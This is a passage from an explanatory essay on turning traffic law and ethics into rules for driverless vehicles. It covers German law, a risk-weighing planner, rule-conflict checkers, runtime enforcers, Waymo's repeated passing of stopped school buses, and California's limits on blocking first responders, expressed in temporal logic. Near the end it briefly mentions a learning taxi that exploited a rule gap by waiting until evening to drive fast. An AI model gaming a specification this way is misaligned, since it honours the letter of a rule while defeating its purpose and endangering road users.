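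The second row is a little weaker than the commission's version because the Act puts life first but does not expressly rank injury above property damage. In the third row, the word "further" is unclear. One could read it as allowing the system to weigh the number of lives, as long as it ignores who the people are. Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the Act follows the commission and the constitutional court in rejecting such weighing, but they want lawmakers to say so clearly. They argue that companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide the question.

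Parliament hardly changed these provisions. The government's bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), already contained all three requirements. But it defined the "minimal-risk state", in which a vehicle in difficulty stops, in terms of the safety of other road users and third parties. The Act added the safety of the vehicle's occupants.

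The Act also requires a vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law to stop in a safe place and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. This could settle the case of the van that blocks a lane beside a solid line, if crossing the line there is illegal, but it does not help in an emergency that lasts one second.

The Act relies on the manufacturer's binding declaration and on official approval as evidence that a vehicle meets the requirements. The vehicle's keeper must store data such as position, speed and acceleration after accidents and near-accidents. The required data don't include the manoeuvres that the planner rejected or what it detected about the people nearby, so they could not show on their own that a vehicle had discriminated by age. But they do include the software version, which investigators could run in the paired test described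 above.

Few vehicles have tested these provisions in practice. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), driverless systems were not yet in use in Germany in significant numbers in May 2026.

### A planner that distributes risk

Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tried to build ethical principles into a planner. They focus more on ordinary driving than on choosing a victim in a crash. In ordinary driving, a vehicle shifts risk between people whenever it decides how far to stay from a cyclist or a truck. Their planner, published in 2023, combines five principles: keep total risk low, give priority to the worst-off, treat people equally, take responsibility into account and stay below a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

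The first three principles can disagree. Suppose the vehicle passes between a cyclist and a truck, and the risks of serious injury, in millionths, are:

| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path in the middle | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Path nearer the cyclist | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The path nearer the cyclist has the lower total risk, but the middle path is better for the worst-off person and spreads the risk more equally. A simplified version of the planner adds the last three columns and chooses the path with the lower sum, which is the middle path, with 9 against 12. If the total risk counts five times as much as each of the other two, the path nearer the cyclist has the lower sum, with 32 against 33.

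The argument about companies' legitimacy also applies to these weights, since somebody has to set them. A planner that adds up risks also conflicts with the ethics code, because it may increase the cyclist's risk to reduce the passenger's by more, and the commission accepts such programming only if it makes everyone safer. The planner might still make everyone safer over many journeys, if cyclists also benefit from it elsewhere, but one would have to show this.

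The philosopher Patrick Lin had earlier objected that software designed to minimise harm in a crash would penalise people for protecting themselves. If a vehicle had to hit one of two motorcyclists, the software would steer it into the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. It's unclear whether the German rule forbids this, because a helmet is not obviously a personal feature.

### When, then, unless

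The ethics code came from one commission, but a vehicle's developers may also need rules from doctors, lawyers, psychologists and passengers. SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, have a simple form that such people can write themselves. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team writes these rules. The team starts with a principle such as autonomy and looks for a proxy the machine can detect, such as whether a person agrees. It then writes a rule of the form "when this happens, then the machine does that, unless a certain condition holds".

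Here are three such rules for a driverless taxi. The first reflects the Road Traffic Act, which lets occupants switch off the driving system at any time and requires the vehicle to then stop safely. The second comes from a traffic lawyer and the third from a doctor. Capitalized words are events, and the others are conditions the vehicle can check.

```
R1  when StopRequested then StopVehicle within 30 seconds
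    unless inTunnel then LeaveTunnel

R2  when EnterNoStoppingZone then not StopVehicle within 60 seconds

R3  when StopRequested and passengerUnwell
    then StopVehicle within 45 seconds
    unless inTunnel then LeaveTunnel
```

Each rule looks reasonable on its own, but R1 and R2 conflict if a passenger asks to stop during the first 30 seconds of a no-stopping zone. For example, if the request comes 10 seconds after the taxi enters the zone, R1 requires the taxi to stop by second 40 and R2 forbids this until second 60. R3 is redundant because R1 already requires a faster stop for everyone.

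The team might resolve the conflict by extending the limit in R1 to 90 seconds. R1 and R2 are then compatible, but R3 is no longer redundant, and it conflicts with R2 if an unwell passenger asks to stop in the first 15 seconds. If the team had already deleted R3, it would not notice that people who feel ill may now have to wait 90 seconds. It seems better to leave R1 unchanged and add an exception to R2 for stop requests. But if the program checks the exception only when the taxi enters the zone, it will miss a request made ten seconds later.

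### Finding faults in a set of rules

Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, present a tool that looks for five kinds of fault. The examples use the taxi:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A rule that can never apply without a violation | R1, if another rule forbids stopping for 40 seconds after every request |
| A conflict in some situations | R1 and R2 |
| A redundant rule | R3 |
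| Rules that are too strict | under R2, the taxi can't drop anyone at an address 20 seconds into the zone |
| Rules that are not sufficient | a passenger asks to stop in a tunnel, and once the taxi has left it, no rule requires it to stop |

For the last two, the team has to specify what the system is for and what must never happen, so the tool can't find an insufficient rule if nobody has thought of the danger.

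The tool translates the rules into first-order logic and examines them as a whole set. Another tool, SLEEC-TK, translates them into a language for timed processes and uses a model checker to compare pairs of rules. Some conflicts only appear among three or more rules. Suppose the taxi must stop within 30 seconds of a request, open its doors within 5 seconds of stopping, and keep them closed for 40 seconds after the request. The taxi can follow any two of these rules but not all three.

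Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a care robot that must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm sounding. If it finds someone on the floor who doesn't want help, it must not call for help for the next four minutes. If the alarm sounds within the first two minutes of that ban, the robot has to break one of the rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict but may delay the call about the fire. An exception for smoke would avoid the delay.

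Conflicts seem to be common when people from different fields write rules. Kolyakov and colleagues asked two engineers, a doctor, a lawyer, a psychologist, a safety analyst, a philosopher and an ethicist to write rules for several systems. The eight wrote 233 rules, and an earlier version of the tool found 40 faults in them, about one for every six rules.

The researchers then improved the tool's explanations and tested them with four people, who all resolved faults faster with the new version. This is weak evidence, because each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also autocompleted what they typed.

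The test drew on four of the nine case studies in which the tool's components had been used: a robot that assists elderly people, a forest-protection system, a health monitor and SafeAD, which manages a driver's attentiveness. Only SafeAD concerns road vehicles, and those are cars that still need an attentive driver. In one SafeAD conflict, the tool's old version listed 21 measured values and the new version listed three. The two people who worked with the old version each used one of the 21.

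### Enforcing the rules while the machine runs

A consistent set of rules doesn't guarantee that a machine follows them. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, add a separate program that watches the machine, works out which rule applies and corrects the machine's behaviour. Engineers can add or remove rules without rebuilding the rest of the system. They tested the program in simulation and on a real robot, with nine rules for a humanoid that helps people with diabetes through meals and exercises in a rehabilitation centre. The program kept the robot within the rules and took very little extra time. They did not test it on a road vehicle, which has less time to decide.

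The enforcer has to know which exception wins if several apply. In this system, the last one on the list does. Suppose a fire officer adds a second exception to R1 (and to R3):

```
R1  when StopRequested then StopVehicle within 30 seconds
    unless inTunnel then LeaveTunnel
    unless smokeInCabin then StopVehicle within 10 seconds
```

If there is smoke in the cabin while the taxi is in a tunnel, the taxi stops within 10 seconds. Reversing the two exceptions would make it drive on to the exit with the passenger in the smoke.

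The order can also be unclear to the people who write the rules. In one of the robot's rules, the last exception suspends the exercises and alerts a nurse if the patient has physical problems. Under the stated principle, this exception should take priority whenever its condition holds. But De Sanctis and colleagues explain that it takes effect only after the robot has encouraged the patient to continue. The two readings differ for a patient who is in pain from the start, because only under the second does the robot encourage the patient before suspending the exercises.

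Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, consider "unless" too ambiguous for machines and replace it with "if, then, else". R1 would become "if there is smoke, stop within 10 seconds; else, if the taxi is in a tunnel, leave the tunnel; else, stop within 30 seconds". This is clearer, but the engineer has to put the strongest exception first. In the original order, the request would come first, so the taxi would always stop within 30 seconds and the program would never reach the exceptions.

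### Degrees of old age

Assadi and Inverardi also use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Their example is a healthcare robot that should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but should open them even then if the user is highly distressed. A top counts 0.4 towards being dressed, trousers 0.5 and socks 0.1. The threshold is 0.8, so someone in a top and trousers, at 0.9, counts as dressed. The robot estimates distress from age, heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature.

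The numbers depend on somebody's choices, as do the degrees of satisfaction in signal temporal logic. Here, at least, the user makes those choices by deciding what counts as dressed. Pedestrians can't give every passing vehicle such instructions, so a developer or regulator would have to choose for them.

Fuzzy logic might still suit the duty of care towards elderly people, since people become elderly gradually. In the function that Assadi and Inverardi take from Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy logic, people up to 50 are not old at all, a 55-year-old is old to degree 0.5 and a 60-year-old to degree 0.8. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h could slow down by 20 km/h multiplied by this degree, passing the 55-year-old at 40 km/h and the 60-year-old at 34 km/h. It would have to estimate their ages from camera images, with some error. If it could no longer avoid hitting one of them, it would have to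 disregard these estimates in choosing between them.

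## Stopped school buses and emergency scenes: clear rules broken in service

In most of the earlier cases, it was hard to work out what a rule required. American law on stopped school buses is much clearer, yet Waymo's robotaxis have broken it repeatedly since 2025. Expectations for emergency scenes were vague, and in 2026 regulators began to set numerical requirements.

### From the first reports to the recall query

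On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm, a hinged stop sign. After a media report, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, partly because Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

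By 20 November, the Austin Independent School District in Texas had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. It listed them in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one video, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road. Five of the violations happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that a software update was in place.

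Waymo filed a recall on 10 December for all 3,067 vehicles with the affected software. According to its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), the cars had already received the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five late violations may involve cars that didn't have it yet. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. The other violations in Austin may have gone uncited or had a different cause.

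The violations continued after the update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that the Austin district had counted about two dozen by January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation. Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

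Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had said he was confident that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

Both statements are hard to assess from outside. A car can break the rule without anyone issuing a citation, and the months since March include the summer holidays. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires a rate, which depends on how often the cars meet a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for that number in its December 2025 *Information Request ID PE25013-1*. But according to Bot Mutiny, the agency withheld even the total number of incidents from its published summary as confidential.

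### The Texas rule as a formula

Texas Transportation Code's *Section 545.066. Passing a School Bus; Offense* (2019) requires drivers approaching from either direction to stop before reaching a school bus that has stopped on the road for students with its visual signal on. They may not proceed until the bus starts moving again, its driver signals them to go, or the visual signal is off.

Drivers don't have to stop if the bus is on a separate roadway. Under the definition in Texas Transportation Code's *Passing a School Bus; Offense*, this requires a physical barrier, a space closed to vehicles or a dividing section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane in the middle is not enough. Leaving out a further exception for some controlled-access highways, one can write the rule with these propositions:

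- t: ahead of the vehicle is a school bus that has stopped for students with its signal on
- d: the bus is on a separate roadway
- p: some part of the vehicle is level with the bus
- h: the vehicle is stationary
- r: the bus has moved off, its driver has waved the vehicle on, or the signal is off

The rule then becomes two formulas, one for stopping and one for staying stopped:

1. □((t ∧ ¬d) → (¬p W (h ∨ r)))
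2. □((t ∧ ¬d ∧ h) → (h W r))

W is the "weak until" operator. It works like U, except that the second part never has to come true, so a car that is still waiting correctly when the recording ends passes.

The definition of r must also keep r true after the bus driver has waved. Otherwise the duty returns as soon as the driver lowers their hand, because □ applies the rule again at every moment. The second formula also treats a car that creeps forward a metre in a queue as proceeding, which a court might not.

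The Texas section has no rule for a car that is already beside the bus. If the signal comes on at that moment, t is false, so the car breaks nothing by driving on. If the car has passed illegally, one of the formulas has failed, but neither contains a duty for what comes next. A designer has to add a contrary-to-duty obligation. With x for "someone on foot is on the road near the bus" and c for "the vehicle drives clear at walking pace", it could be:

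- O(h / p ∧ x)
- O(c / p ∧ ¬x)

A car beside the bus ought to stop if someone is on the road and otherwise ought to leave the area slowly. The first obligation would have required the car in the Austin video to stop even after it first broke the rules. Another designer might prefer that the car always stop, although a stationary car beside a bus can hide children from other drivers.

NHTSA's information request uses a wider definition than Texas law. It covers passing a bus that is starting to extend its stop arm, and passing at any time while the arm is out, with no exception for separate roadways. An incident that meets this definition is therefore not necessarily an offence in Texas.

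### Why the cars drove on

Waymo's recall filing describes a conflict between a software function that makes the car wait for a loading school bus and one that keeps it from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. The recall update gave priority to waiting for the bus.

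In rulebook terms, the two rules were in the wrong order. The old prediction software didn't report an obstruction in these situations, so the fault had done no harm before August, and test drives with that software would have missed it. A tool that searches for conflicts between rules, like the one for the taxi's stop requests, could probably have found the fault without any driving, if somebody had written down both rules.

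A monitor would have caught these violations easily. The car had recognised the bus, so it had all the information a monitor needed, and formula 2 becomes false as soon as the car moves. Waymo found its first known case, from 22 September, through field monitoring. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the last cars received the fix on 17 November. The delay came after detection, so a better formula would not have shortened it.

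The Atlanta incident seems to have had a different cause. The bus partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and Waymo said the car could not see the flashing lights or stop sign, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*. If so, t was false in the car's own data, and an onboard monitor would have reported no violation. False facts had the same effect on the robot arm in the Queensland researchers' logic. A monitor with access to a camera on the bus would have detected the violation.

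Engineers could instead treat every stationary school bus as loading unless the car can see that its signals are off. The car would then also wait behind parked buses until somebody told it to go.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a remote assistant's error in Austin on 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped on a street with two lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, so oncoming traffic had to stop too. The first oncoming vehicle to stop was a Waymo car with nobody inside. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

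If a monitor accepts the assistant's answer as a fact, t becomes false and the trace looks lawful. If it checks the camera images instead, formula 2 fails. An engineer could add a defeater so that a detected stop arm blocks the conclusion that the car may go, whatever the assistant answered. The car would then have to ask again or keep waiting.

| Cause | Monitor using the car's own facts | Monitor using an independent recording | Was the rule in doubt? |
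|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong priority in the software | catches it | catches it | no |
| Signals hidden from the car | misses it | catches it | hardly |
| Wrong answer from remote staff | misses it if the answer counts as a fact | catches it | no |

The Texas wording, "from either direction", does not clearly cover a car leaving a driveway next to the bus. But that wording doesn't apply in Atlanta, Georgia, and Waymo's explanation was about what the car could see rather than what the law allowed.

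Nobody has publicly established what caused most of the violations after November 2025. Perception may have played a part, since The Verge reported that Peña told the Senate Waymo was working with the Austin district to collect data on different lighting patterns. The reversed priority could have worked as intended without preventing violations that had other causes.

### A rule that needs only a clock

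The Austin district's letter also demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. This is also a specification, and a much easier one to meet, because a car needs only a clock to follow it and doesn't have to see a stop arm or rely on an answer from anyone in Michigan. Waymo refused the demand. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to suspend operations when there is proof that its software is breaking traffic law, and points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

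The demand would have cut Waymo's service by more than eight hours a day. If its cars pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do, replacing them with human drivers during those hours might make students less safe. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the rate of violations per encounter, which Waymo should have to supply because it wants to keep driving.

### From "do not obstruct" to a time limit

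People agree that robotaxis should keep out of the way of firefighters, police and ambulances. In August 2023, Cruise robotaxis in California blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the state's only tool was to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit. The Department of Motor Vehicles instead agreed with Cruise that the company would voluntarily halve its fleet.

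Some duties near emergency vehicles were already precise. The Texas Transportation Code's *Passing Certain Vehicles*, for example, requires drivers on some multi-lane roads to leave the lane closest to a stationary emergency vehicle with its signals on. But that rule covers driving past a fire engine, and the complaint about robotaxis was that they blocked fire engines.

In 2026, the US Department of Transportation urged developers to fix the problem and called a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders" a danger to the public, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. This left the expectation vague, because "safely interact" is as open-textured as "safe gap". Texas's new rules regulate the companies through licensing, required emergency response plans and stronger oversight, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency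 response incidents* (2026) reported in June. An official can check that a company has a plan, but this doesn't establish what its cars will do at a fire.

California chose numbers. The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, as announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies have to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic order to clear an area, with a limit of two minutes. Let g stand for "officials order vehicles out of the area", i for "the vehicle is in the area" and e for "officials have lifted the order". With times in seconds, the second requirement could be:

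□(g → ◇[0,120](¬i W e))

The shorter formula □(g → ◇[0,120]¬i) would let a car leave after one minute and drive straight back in.

Even an exact time limit needs interpretation. In FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, the two minutes start when officials transmit the order, but in KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, they start when the company receives it. The difference matters if a failing mobile network delays the order, as might happen in a large fire. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes an order to direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. That could mean that the cars must be out by then, or only that the company must have instructed them by then. If fire engines blocked a car in, the company might comply under the second reading but not the first.

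### What thirty minutes leaves out

In October 2026, Moon (2026), in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*, reported a further rule that penalises a company if its vehicle blocks responders for more than 30 minutes. With k for "the vehicle is blocking responders" and times in minutes, a vehicle avoids the penalty if

□(k → ◇[0,30]¬k).

The fixed time limit makes the rule much easier to enforce. A fire captain can note when a car arrived and when it left, and the company can't argue that the delay was reasonable in the circumstances. A monitor can apply the same test to the car's trace.

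Under the formula, a car that blocks the way for 29 minutes incurs no penalty. Yet a five-minute delay may kill a patient in cardiac arrest, while a car that stands in front of a parked police car for 40 minutes may harm nobody. The formula also restarts the count whenever the blockage ends, so a car can block a street for 29 minutes, move aside briefly and block it for another 29 without a violation. Four cars can also block the same street for 20 minutes each, one after another. Regulators can close these gaps by adding up the minutes for each scene instead of each car.

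The number also does not define k. If a fire engine can squeeze past a stationary robotaxi but loses 20 seconds, somebody still has to decide whether the robotaxi was blocking it.

A car that blocks an ambulance for 29 minutes violates everyone's expectations, even if the fine applies only after 30. Engineers could easily copy the 30-minute threshold into the planner, where it would work like a tolerance in a rulebook and make any shorter blockage permissible. A learning system can exploit such a gap, as Alcaraz's taxi did when it learned to wait until evening so that it could drive fast. It would be safer for the specification to count every minute of blockage as a violation and use the 30-minute limit only for the fine.

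The fine may be less useful than a public record of the minutes lost at each scene. Koopman, quoted in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, argues that a ticket of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and he sees some validity in the view that keeping score is enough motivation. A public record would show a company's progress from 29 minutes to two, which a count of fines would not show.
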